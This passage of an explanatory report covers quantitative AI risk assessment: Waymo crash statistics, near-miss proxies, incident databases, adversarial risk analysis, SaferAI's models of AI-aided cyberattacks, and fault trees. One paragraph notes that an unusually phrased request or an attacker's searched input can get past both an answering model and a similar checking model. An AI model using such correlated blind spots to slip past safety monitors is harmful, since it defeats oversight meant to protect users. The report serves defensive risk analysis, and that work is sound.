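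Waymo's other figures imply only three crashes with a serious injury or a death by June 2026, so at most three were fatal, unless Waymo left some out because it could not obtain a police report. The total number of fatal crashes is probably two or three.

The Waymo in Tempe does not seem to have caused the death, but human drivers also get into fatal crashes that are not their fault. A fair comparison has to include such crashes for both or exclude them for both.

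At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. To estimate Waymo's rate, an assessor can use a *gamma distribution* as the prior. With parameters a and b, its density is proportional to λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ), where λ is the death rate, and its mean is a/b. If k deaths occur in t miles, the posterior is another gamma distribution, with parameters a + k and b + t. Its mean is:

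(a + k) / (b + t)

The prior therefore has the same effect as *a* deaths in *b* miles of earlier driving. Suppose the assessor chooses a weak prior whose mean is the human rate, with *a* = 1. With distance in units of 100 million miles, *b* is 1/1.09, or 0.917, and *t* is 2.713. If each of the two known crashes killed one person, the posterior mean is 3/3.63, or 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles. There is a 95% probability that the rate lies between 0.17 and 1.99, so the top of the range is about 12 times the bottom. The probability that Waymo's rate is below the human rate is 76%, up from 63% under the prior alone.

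This calculation treats Waymo too harshly, because the two rates measure different things. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death, but both cars were in a fatal crash. Waymo's count includes every fatal crash that involved one of its cars, so the human rate should also count each vehicle involved. In Teoh and colleagues' data, this happened 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles of human driving, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crash involvements over Waymo's distance instead of three. The table repeats the calculation with both rates, each time using a weak prior whose mean is the human rate:

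| Human rate per 100 million miles | Waymo's fatal crashes | Waymo's estimated rate (95% range) | Probability that it is below the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 2 | 0.83 (0.17 to 1.99) | 76% |
| 1.09 deaths | 3 | 1.10 (0.30 to 2.42) | 56% |
| 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes | 2 | 0.95 (0.20 to 2.28) | 97% |
| 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes | 3 | 1.26 (0.34 to 2.77) | 92% |

The better comparison favours Waymo, but the estimate is very uncertain, and one more crash would change it noticeably. The human rate also covers the urban areas as a whole, not just the streets that Waymo uses most. A classical test is less favourable to Waymo. If its cars had the human rate of 2.2, there would still be a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes, which is slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

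The same method gives a much firmer result for injuries. Based on 183 injury crashes, the 95% range for Waymo's rate is 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. The prior hardly affects this range, and even its upper end is about a fifth of Waymo's benchmark for human drivers.

Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence that the software avoids human mistakes such as speeding. They provide little evidence about deaths that only an automated car would cause, because the sample could not include such crashes.

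### Whether the rate stays constant

These calculations assume that Waymo's rate is the same for every mile, although the company keeps changing its software and adding new areas. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said these changes make it hard to draw definitive conclusions from the older miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of its record, and that splitting it by software version would leave too few crashes to analyse.

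The totals provide some evidence that the average has been steady. At the end of 2025, after about 170 million miles, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The figure was the same at the end of March 2026, after more than 220 million miles (Waymo, 2026), and at the end of June. Injury crashes must therefore have been about as frequent over the 100 million miles driven in the first half of 2026 as before, unless the benchmark changed substantially.

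A steady average crash rate does not rule out a bad software release. In those six months, Waymo's cars drove just under 4 million miles a week and would have had about 2.6 injury crashes in a typical week. A release that doubled the rate would cause about five a week, but even without such a release, about one week in eight would have at least five by chance. Deaths are so rare that detecting a doubling in their rate would take years.

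Early results from a new city can be misleading. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% above the human one, but this was based on only two crashes in just over half a million miles. Waymo's cars have since driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, so its record cannot show how the cars would perform in a snowy city.

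Zhao and colleagues note that the overall rate might stay constant while the learned components change, because simple safety subsystems that do not change might prevent most accidents. They also cite an earlier study in which the accident rates of autonomous vehicles appeared constant over time, but they do not consider this enough to justify assuming a constant rate.

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025 and paused them nationwide in May 2026 after incidents in construction zones. It made corrections and gradually resumed the service from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. Six days later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing that incident and another in which a Waymo car tried to get round police cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in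 all its markets.

Waymo says that the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in its injury statistics, which also do not cover freeways. The incidents show that a repair can fail, so assessors should not assume that the failure rate falls after each repair.

The three cars that entered the same closure are also evidence against treating every mile as independent. If each car had a separate one-in-a-million chance of making this mistake, three cars making it on the same day would be extraordinarily unlikely. Cars with the same software can all fail when they meet the same situation. In a larger example, Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, China, in April 2026, including on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have resulted. The gamma calculation therefore leaves out the possibility that a fleet could drive for years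 with few deaths and then have many on one day.

### Disengagements and near misses

A company testing self-driving cars with a human on board can record *disengagements*, the occasions when the human takes control. A fall in disengagements per mile looks like rapid progress. Zhao and colleagues consider extrapolating this trend useful for planning tests but reject it as a basis for safety claims.

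One problem is that most disengagements do not prevent a crash. Suppose a car has 1,000 disengagements per million miles, of which 1% prevent a crash. A year later it has 100, but 20% of them prevent a crash. Disengagements have fallen by 90%, but the crashes that the human had to prevent have doubled from 10 to 20. This could happen if engineers fixed many harmless faults, such as hesitating at junctions, and introduced one dangerous fault.

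The count also depends on the driver. Drivers who trust the car more take over less often, even if the car has not improved, and drivers who fail to notice a danger do not take over at all. A company can also reduce the count by testing on easier roads.

A *near miss*, such as emergency braking that just avoids a collision, is more closely related to accidents. An assessor can estimate the crash rate by multiplying the rate of near misses by the probability that a near miss becomes a crash. Suppose a new version has 400 near misses in 10 million miles, and in earlier driving two crashes occurred for every 1,000 near misses. The estimate is 0.8 crashes per 10 million miles.

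The precision of this estimate depends on how many crashes the assessor used to calculate the link between near misses and crashes. The 400 near misses give the near-miss rate a typical error of 5%. But if the link comes from only two crashes, the link and the final estimate both have a typical error of about 71%, and recording more near misses would hardly help. If the link came from 100 crashes and 50,000 near misses, the final estimate's typical error would be about 11%. The assessor could then learn much more from the near misses in the new version's 10 million miles than from the crashes, of which there would probably be one or none.

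This works only if the link between near misses and crashes stays the same for the new version. Waymo's record allows a rough test of a similar assumption about the link between injury crashes and serious crashes. In the human benchmark, about 5.7% of injury crashes cause a serious injury or a death. At that rate, about 10 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but only three were. Many of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, which may tend to be less severe than the mix of crashes in the human benchmark.

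In this case, the link between near misses and crashes in human driving would have been too pessimistic, but for another system it could be too optimistic. A car that detects most dangers late might have many near misses and few crashes. A car that detects nearly everything but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at all might have few near misses and still crash without warning. If the car's own software identifies the near misses, it will also fail to record any that involve a pedestrian it did not detect.

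### Records for other learned components

Few other systems have a record as informative as Waymo's. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that US companies have to report crashes of automated cars but not the miles they drive, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. Tesla also redacts almost all the important details from its crash reports. In China, Apollo Go says its cars have driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the government does not publish crash data.

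The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, including devices that use AI. It warns that these reports alone cannot establish how often a device fails, because many events go unreported and the number of uses is unknown. Failures of a learned component may also be harder to notice than a car crash. If a network overlooks a tumour on a scan, the patient may learn of the tumour only months later, and the doctor may never connect the late diagnosis with the software.

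Language model developers have better information about use, because they can count the messages. As the previous section described, OpenAI grades a sample of real conversations and can calculate how often its graders detect a given kind of misbehaviour. Outsiders usually see only the cases that somebody makes public. The number of published cases equals the number of uses times the probability of failure times the share of failures that people report. Suppose a model receives 2.5 billion messages a day, and the public learns of 100 cases of a particular harmful answer in a year. The probability of that answer would be about one in 9 billion messages if people reported every case, but about one in 900,000 if they reported only one case in 10,000.

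Incident databases have the same limitation. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI, depends largely on press reports, so it contains mainly incidents that journalists notice and consider worth publishing. A rise in entries could mean that AI systems fail more often, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested in reporting the failures.

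Inclusion in a database does not show that the AI caused the harm. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026) describes a crash in Phoenix in November 2026 that sent three people to hospital. An oncoming car hit one of two stationary Waymos at speed, and a local broadcaster reported that the oncoming car's driver was the person in critical condition. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a page from an unofficial tracker of federal crash reports, states that involvement in a crash does not establish fault.

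Even in the official federal database, record counts can be misleading. Teoh and colleagues found that its 1,692 records for automated cars described only 977 separate incidents, because companies filed updates and sometimes two companies reported the same crash. In June 2025, NHTSA also raised the reporting threshold for minor damage, so the number of records would fall after that date even if the cars had not changed.

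Such databases are most useful for discovering kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. They can also give a minimum failure rate if the number of uses is known and somebody has confirmed that the system caused the recorded incidents. A safety claim needs a maximum failure rate, which these databases can provide only with an estimate of how many failures went unreported.

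## How likely an attack is and how likely it is to succeed

A long record of normal use is little help in estimating the risk of attack, because attackers choose where to strike. Suppose a system has ten parts they could target, and an attack succeeds 1% of the time against eight of them and 30% of the time against the other two. If attackers picked a part at random, 6.8% of attacks would succeed, but an attacker who knows the weak parts would succeed 30% of the time. Making one weak part as strong as the eight others would lower the random attacker's success rate to 3.9%, but the informed attacker would switch to the remaining weak part and still succeed 30% of the time.

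The number of attacks also depends on the defences and the reward. If an attempt costs $1,000 and a success pays $10,000, attacking is profitable only when the chance of success is above 10%. Strengthening both weak parts would therefore deter most people who attack for money. If the reward later rose to $200,000, attacking would be profitable again at a 1% chance of success, although the system had not changed.

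Five years without an attack may mean only that nobody has yet found the system worth attacking. The rule of three can't reliably bound future attacks from such a record, because it holds only if the future resembles the past. Successful attacks also tend to cluster, since other attackers can copy a method that has worked once. An assessor has to estimate how often people will attack and how likely the methods they would choose are to succeed.

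### Predicting an opponent's choice

Game theory is the standard mathematical approach to conflicts between attackers and defenders. Analysts usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no participant could gain by changing only their own strategy. To find one, they generally assume that each side knows the other's goals and beliefs. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) object that this is unrealistic in security, where opponents hide such information. They add that the defences recommended by game theory tend to be expensive, because it assumes a ruthless and perfectly logical opponent.

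*Adversarial risk analysis* analyses the problem from the defender's point of view and treats the attacker's choice as uncertain. The defender states probability distributions for what the attacker wants, can do and believes. A computer then draws one possible attacker from these distributions, works out that attacker's best action, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of simulated attackers who choose an action is the defender's estimate of its probability. The defender repeats the simulation for each possible defence and picks the one with the best expected result.

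For example, suppose a company uses a neural network to reject forged invoices. A fraudster will send one if the expected gain exceeds the cost, including the risk of prosecution. The company doesn't know the fraudster's situation, so it considers two equally likely values for each unknown:

| What the company does not know | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster's gain if the invoice passes | $1,000 | $10,000 |
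| Fraudster's cost of trying | $300 | $1,500 |
| Chance of passing, as the fraudster sees it | 10% | 40% |

These values describe eight equally likely fraudsters. A fraudster who hopes for $10,000 and thinks there is a 10% chance of getting it expects to gain $1,000, and so would attack at a cost of $300 but not $1,500. Four of the eight would attack, so the probability of an attack is 50%. If forged invoices actually pass 20% of the time, the company has a 10% chance of losing money to such an attack.

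Now suppose the company retrains the network and halves the true chance of passing to 10%. If the fraudster learns of this and halves their estimate, only three of the eight possible fraudsters still attack, and the chance of a loss falls to 3.75%. If the fraudster doesn't learn of it, the chance of a loss falls only to 5%. This difference comes entirely from what the fraudster believes, so an assessor who looked only at the network's error rate would miss it.

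Besides aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, Banks and colleagues consider *concept uncertainty*, which is doubt about how the opponent makes decisions. The fraudster, for example, might not calculate expected gains at all. A defender can allow for this by assigning a probability to each of several ways the opponent might decide and simulating them all.

Some attackers may repeat what they have done before, in which case their record is useful. Suppose a defender knows of three methods and has seen them used six times, once and never, respectively. A simple Bayesian estimate adds one to each count before calculating the shares, which gives 70%, 20% and 10%. The 10% for the method never seen comes entirely from the prior.

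Attackers may also try to predict the defender, who may try to predict their prediction, and so on. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess. Each extra level requires the defender to estimate more quantities with less evidence, so Banks and colleagues suggest that the defender stop adding levels when there is no more information to base the estimates on.

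Accidents and attacks can go into the same model. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) treats an unintentional physical threat as a chance event and a cyberattack as a decision by someone who can see the defences first. In a small example from *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021), the attacker does best to attack the target only if it is undefended. The defender should therefore pay for the defence and expect no attack. The absence of attacks would not mean that the defence was a waste of money, because the attacker would attack if it were removed.

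### A spam filter that expects disguises

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) applied this approach to a learned spam filter in *Adversarial classification*. An ordinary filter learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate email. Suppose "meeting" appears in 10% of legitimate messages and 1% of spam. The word then makes a message look legitimate, so spammers have a reason to add it. If the defender expects 30% of spammers to add it to messages that lack it, the word should appear in about 31% of spam, roughly three times its rate in legitimate messages, which makes it evidence of spam.

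The researchers' filter makes this kind of correction for every message. It accounts for the original messages a spammer could have altered to produce the one received, and for how likely the spammer would be to make each alteration. The researchers estimate those likelihoods by simulating spammers with different goals, costs and beliefs about the filter.

The experiment used 4,601 emails, each represented by which of 54 words it contained. An ordinary filter was trained on three quarters of the emails. In the rest, a simulated spammer could add one word to each spam message to disguise it. The ordinary filter then missed much of the altered spam, whereas the filter designed to account for such disguises classified more than 90% of all messages correctly. It even did better than the ordinary filter had done on unaltered messages.

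The first test was easy because the simulated spammer's goals and costs matched the averages built into the filter. Naveiro and colleagues then changed the spammer's beliefs to differ from the filter's assumptions, and accuracy stayed above 87%. This is good evidence that the method can tolerate a somewhat wrong picture of the attacker, but it doesn't show what happens when the attacker does something the defender never considered. If spammers could add or remove any of the 54 words, each message would have about 18 quadrillion possible versions. The defender has to rule out most of these versions to make the calculation feasible, and a real spammer could search the ones ruled out for one that gets past the filter.

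### How insurers price terrorism

Insurers have had to price the risk of deliberate attacks with very little data. After the September 2001 attacks, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed a law under which the government shares the largest losses. Modelling companies then built terrorism models for insurers. These models use experts' estimates of how often terrorists will attempt an attack, and apply game theory to distribute the attempts among targets according to their value and protection.

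Insurers also limit their possible losses without estimating how often attacks happen. They calculate what a specified attack, such as a large vehicle bomb, would cost them at a given address, and cap how much property they insure nearby. A company whose customers all rely on the same learned component could similarly calculate its loss if one attack worked against all of them.

This precedent shows that a business can make decisions about attacks without a long record of them. It is weaker evidence that anyone can accurately estimate how often attacks happen, because the government covers much of the most extreme losses and large attacks are too rare to show whether the premiums were right.

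### Nine models of AI-aided cyberattacks

Attackers can also use AI as a tool, in which case the assessor has to estimate how much it helps them. SaferAI, a French non-profit, published one of the first systematic attempts in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The others include data theft, ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure. For each, they calculated:

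expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

They estimated each factor first for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help, and then for attackers with AI of a given ability. Even modest changes can add up to a large one, as these invented numbers show:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
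| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Probability of success | 10% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected annual damage | $20 million | $71 million | 3.6 |

The expected damage rises to 3.6 times its original level, even though no single factor doubles. To see which factor matters most, the researchers compare the logarithms of the ratios, because the ratios multiply but their logarithms add. By this measure, the higher probability of success accounts for 46% of the increase and the larger number of attackers for 32%.

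Murray and colleagues divide each attack into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assume that the attack fails if any stage fails. They ask for the probability that each stage succeeds given that the previous one did, and multiply the answers to get the attack's probability of success.

Ignoring the condition that an attacker has completed the earlier stages can make an estimate far too low. Suppose an attacker has to get into a network, extend their access and then cause damage. One attacker in five is skilled and has an 80% chance of completing each stage they reach, while the rest have a 10% chance. Overall, 24% of attackers complete the first stage. Most of these are skilled, so 57% of them complete the second stage, and 76% of those who complete the second stage complete the third. The probability of success is 0.24 × 0.57 × 0.76, or about 10%.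 An expert who forgot the condition might estimate 24% for every stage, because that is the average chance across all attackers. The product would then be 1.4%, more than seven times too low.

Treating each stage as either a success or a failure leaves out partial successes, such as when an attacker gets in but leaves traces that help the defender later. Murray and colleagues accept this limitation to keep the number of questions manageable.

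### From benchmark scores to a range of damage

The researchers used two sets of test tasks to connect these factors to an AI system's ability. Cybench contains 40 security puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench is based on 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Experts estimated each factor's value if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

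The researchers modeled each kind of attack with a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables pointing to it. In this graph, the benchmark scores point to the factors, which determine the damage. A user can enter a new score and see how the estimated damage changes.

Each expert gave a range as well as a best guess, so the result is a distribution of possible damage. The researchers calculate it by Monte Carlo sampling. In each run, they pick an expert at random, draw a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiply the values.

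Sampling one expert at a time keeps each expert's answers together. Suppose one expert gives 50%, 40% and 50% for three stages, and another gives 10% for each. The first expert's answers imply a 10% chance of success and the second's imply 0.1%, so sampling by expert gives an average of about 5%. Averaging the answers for each stage before multiplying would give 30% × 25% × 30%, or 2.25%, which is based on stage probabilities that neither expert gave. Sampling by expert also shows the disagreement, because half the results lie near 10% and half near 0.1%.

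SaferAI also intends the method for other dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control over AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that numbers make a model easier to correct. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and records show no rise, it clearly needs revising. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

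### What the human and AI panels estimated

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They used the IDEA protocol for only one kind of attack, ransomware against small businesses, which still required about 50 estimates from each expert. SaferAI puts the cost at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks.

The panel provides some evidence about how well experts judge their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wider range, unless they know something the others don't. For each expert, Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between how far their best guess was from the group's average and how wide their range was. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts tended to give wider ranges when they were further from the group and others hardly did. A high correlation does not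 show that an expert is right, because the whole group could be wrong.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. With only nine people on the panel, such answers can noticeably affect the result.

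For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers relied on estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it descriptions of five imaginary experts and had it answer as each of them. On the ransomware questions, which the human panel had also answered, the AI estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The AI estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human ones.

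The risk model multiplies quantities together, so errors in them compound. If the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the expected damage would be 37 times too low. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk than the AI estimators did, in some cases more than ten times larger. Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. The five imaginary experts also came from one AI model, so they were not independent. One human expert reviewed all the AI estimates for implausible values but may have missed errors that looked reasonable.

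### What the models show about AI's effect

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time than without it. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs. The estimates were higher still with AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase across all the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

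The researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably, so seven out of nine is not an estimate of the share of all cyberattack types that AI makes worse. The link between the benchmarks and the phishing result is also indirect, because neither benchmark tests how well an AI system deceives people.

The estimated risk fell in the two exceptions, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. The AI estimators' written reasons suggested that the AI tools of the time might hinder or mislead expert attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that the AI estimators' ranges for attackers with AI were often narrower and more symmetrical than the ranges for attackers without it. Leaving out a few very high values lowers the average even if AI makes no difference to the attacker, so part of the fall may come from the method.

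The comparison also needs reliable data on attacks without AI, but attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often conceal attacks or do not notice them. The researchers used data from roughly the previous two or three years, when they believe attackers had not yet widely adopted AI. As AI becomes a normal part of attacks, recent data on attacks without it will become harder to find.

The "AI of the time" dates from October 2025, when the best scores the researchers used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Progress was already fast, as GPT-4o had solved only 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024. AI systems have become far more capable in the year since the study, so its estimates for "current" AI are out of date. Its estimates for AI that solves every task may now be the better guide, although the experts were less certain about them.

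Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They consider their models more suitable for comparisons, such as which defences to prioritise, and for finding where experts disagree. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities. If safeguards blocked some attackers, an assessor could multiply the estimate by the probability of getting past them, but the study omits this factor because people could still get round the safeguards of leading AI models.

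### A network for setting thresholds

A regulator may care less about the expected damage than about whether a new AI system makes the risk unacceptable. AI companies have published thresholds for this, but most are yes-or-no descriptions of what a model can do, with undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found only a few that include numbers. The company Magic, for example, refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI proposed a limit based on whether a model more than doubled an operator's productivity, but later removed it.

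Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network that combines test results, attackers' behaviour, defences and the way an AI system is deployed. Its final variable could have states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". New evidence about any variable would change the probabilities of these states.

A much smaller invented network shows how this could work. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new AI system has a dangerous ability and, independently, a 50% chance that defences against it are strong. Experts give these probabilities that the risk is intolerable:

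| Dangerous ability | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 40% | 10% |
| Absent | 5% | 1% |

Weighting the four cases by their probabilities gives a 9.6% chance that the risk is intolerable. If tests then confirm the dangerous ability, the chance rises to 25%. If the company also proves that the defences are strong, it falls to 10%. A regulator with a limit of 15% would block the system after the first finding and allow it after the second. The network also gives probabilities in the other direction. If the risk turned out to be intolerable, there would be a 78% chance that the dangerous ability was present.

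SaferAI's models follow particular attacks step by step to estimate the damage, and keep defences fixed. The threshold network covers a wider range of influences, including defences, and needs less detail about each attack. Researchers from both groups compare the two approaches in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts. The researchers argue that assessors will need several models, because one that suits a decision about thresholds may not suit the choice of defences.

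A set of scenarios covers only part of the danger, so adding up the damage from SaferAI's nine models would probably give too low a total, even if each model were accurate. This is mainly a problem for setting a threshold, where the regulator wants an upper limit on the risk, and matters little when comparing two defences against the same attack.

In the threshold network, a variable that depends on ten yes-or-no variables needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, and experts would have to supply many of them. Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports are an important source of data, but companies may exaggerate threats in them to sell products. To check a network, they suggest giving it only the information available before a recent incident and seeing whether it would have predicted it. Even an accurate network cannot determine how much risk is intolerable, which they regard as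 a decision for society.

### Profits, defences and the choice of questions

Critics of SaferAI's approach object that its factors affect one another. If AI doubles an attack's chance of success and nothing else changes, the model predicts twice as much damage. But more profitable attacks should attract more attackers, and if their number tripled, the damage would be six times the original amount. Defenders would also respond to heavy losses. If their improvements reduced the chance of success to its original level, the damage would be only three times the original amount. It could fall further as attackers ran out of easy targets. AI can also help defenders find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

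SaferAI's researchers agree that this is a serious limitation. They kept defences fixed partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They could add links between profit, attack volume and defence, but experts would have to estimate the strength of each link, and bad estimates might make the result worse. The threshold network doesn't remove the problem, because a standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, such as attacks leading to better defences that then reduce attacks. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues suggest dividing the model into time steps, simulating individual attackers and defenders, or replacing simple models frequently. All of these take more work, and the workshop's participants doubted that the field had enough resources to keep up.

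Another disagreement is about whether to ask experts so many narrow questions. Critics think an assessor would get a more accurate total by describing a new AI system to the experts in detail and asking how much damage it would cause in a year. The experts could then consider profits, defences and anything else they thought important, including abilities that two benchmarks do not measure. Critics also argue that agreement on the narrow questions can be misleading. If experts agree about every stage of an attack but disagree about the total damage, they must disagree about how the stages fit together, and nobody sees that disagreement when the researchers choose the model themselves.

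SaferAI's researchers reply that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to think about. Two experts may answer a broad question differently because they have imagined different attacks. Some older research also found that breaking a question into parts improves people's estimates, although SaferAI's researchers accept that this may not apply here. Defenders also need to know which stage of an attack AI helps most, which a single total would not show. The researchers concede, however, that the benefit of asking narrow questions may be lost when the model combines the answers. They hope to ask both kinds of question and use the broad answers to correct the detailed model, but have not yet had the money or the experts' time.

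The critics seem right about the total, because the narrow questions leave out large effects such as a rush of new attackers, however carefully they are answered. SaferAI has the better argument about where to put defences, since a broad estimate doesn't show where they are needed. Asking both kinds of question would also let the assessor compare the answers. If the experts' overall estimate were ten times the model's, either the model would be missing something important or the experts would have misjudged the total, and the assessor could ask them to explain the difference.

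## Adding up the parts: fault trees, risk models and safety cases

Engineers often estimate the risk of a whole system from the failure probabilities of its parts. Jackson and colleagues credit the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 with the first large-scale use of the two standard tools for this. A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An *event tree* starts from a triggering event and works forwards to the possible outcomes.

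### A car with a backup

Suppose an automated car uses a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images, and a separate radar system brakes if something is in the way. The unwanted event is that the car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path. This happens if the brakes fail, or if the network and the radar both miss the pedestrian. A fault tree represents these relationships with OR and AND gates. Probabilities multiply at an AND gate if the failures are independent, and small probabilities roughly add at an OR gate. If the network and the radar each miss one pedestrian in 100, and the brakes fail once in a million demands, the probability of the unwanted event is:

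0.01 × 0.01 + 0.000001 = 0.000101, or about 1 in 9,900

The smallest combinations of failures that can cause the event are its *minimal cut sets*. The two here are failure of both the network and the radar, and failure of the brakes alone. Brake failure accounts for only 1% of the total, but a rule like the FAA's on single failures would still require the designer to add a second braking system.

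The event tree begins when a pedestrian steps into the road. In 100,000 such encounters, the network detects 99,000 pedestrians and the car stops in time. The radar detects 990 of the remaining 1,000, but it reacts later, so we assume the car still hits 5% of these people at low speed. In the last 10 encounters, the car does not brake. The event tree therefore gives about 50 low-speed collisions and 10 at full speed. The fault tree would count only the 10 at full speed.

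### When barriers fail together

Both calculations assume that the network and the radar fail independently. But heavy snow might cover both sensors, or a power fault might switch both off. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The *beta-factor model* is a simple way to allow for it. It assumes that a fixed share of each barrier's failures comes from causes that disable all the barriers at once.

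If common causes account for a tenth of each barrier's failures, its failure probability of 0.01 consists of 0.001 from common causes and 0.009 from causes of its own. The probability that both barriers fail is then 0.001 + 0.009², or about 1 in 925, instead of 1 in 10,000. The number of full-speed collisions rises from 10 to about 108, although neither barrier has become less reliable.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two barriers all fail | Three barriers all fail |
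|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

When the share is 10%, adding a third barrier hardly helps. Cutting the share to 1% makes two barriers five times safer than three are at 10%.

Engineers cannot measure this share by testing each barrier separately. They need to know the probability that the radar misses a pedestrian whom the network has already missed, which is 1% if the failures are independent and 10.8% in the example. They can measure it by testing the radar on the network's known misses. If the radar detected the pedestrian in all 300 such cases, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1%, provided that the network's future misses resemble those in the test.

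Barriers built from similar models are especially likely to fail for the same reasons. A company might use one language model to answer users and another to check those answers for dangerous content. If both learned from much the same text, or came from the same base model, an unusually phrased request could get past both. Ron and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiment with AI coding agents. An attacker can make the dependence worse by searching for inputs that defeat both models.

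### Risk bands for general-purpose AI

A power grid consists of generators, lines and transformers whose failure rates engineers know or can model. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that a neural network does not divide into such parts, and that an advanced AI system may fail in ways nobody included in the fault tree.

Their method starts with a list of the system's abilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, an assessor imagines the highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and asks what new harm would become possible. The harm may come from something the system does well, such as planning an attack, or from something it does badly. The assessor then describes the steps that lead to the harm and estimates the probability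 of each step given the earlier ones.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system has a dangerous ability, a 5% chance that somebody would misuse that ability, and a 2% chance that the misuse would kill at least 40,000 people. The product is 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300. The assessor reports only the band it falls in, which is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Most bands cover a factor of ten. Severity has six levels, from at least one death to at least 500 million, with equivalents for other kinds of harm. A table converts each pair of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9, which is 5 in this case.

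Wisakanto and colleagues use bands because they consider exact probabilities falsely precise for events without precedent. In the example, doubling any one of the three probabilities would leave the result in the same band. The table also lets readers compare very different dangers. Level 6 includes both a 1% to 10% chance that at least 700 people die and a chance of between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million that at least 500 million die. Multiplying the probability by the minimum number of deaths gives 7 to 70 for the first and 5 to 50 for the second.

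Two assessors can almost agree and still choose different bands, for example if one estimates a probability of 1 in 900 and the other 1 in 1,100. The scale also has a gap near the bottom, so a probability of 1 in 10 billion falls in no band.

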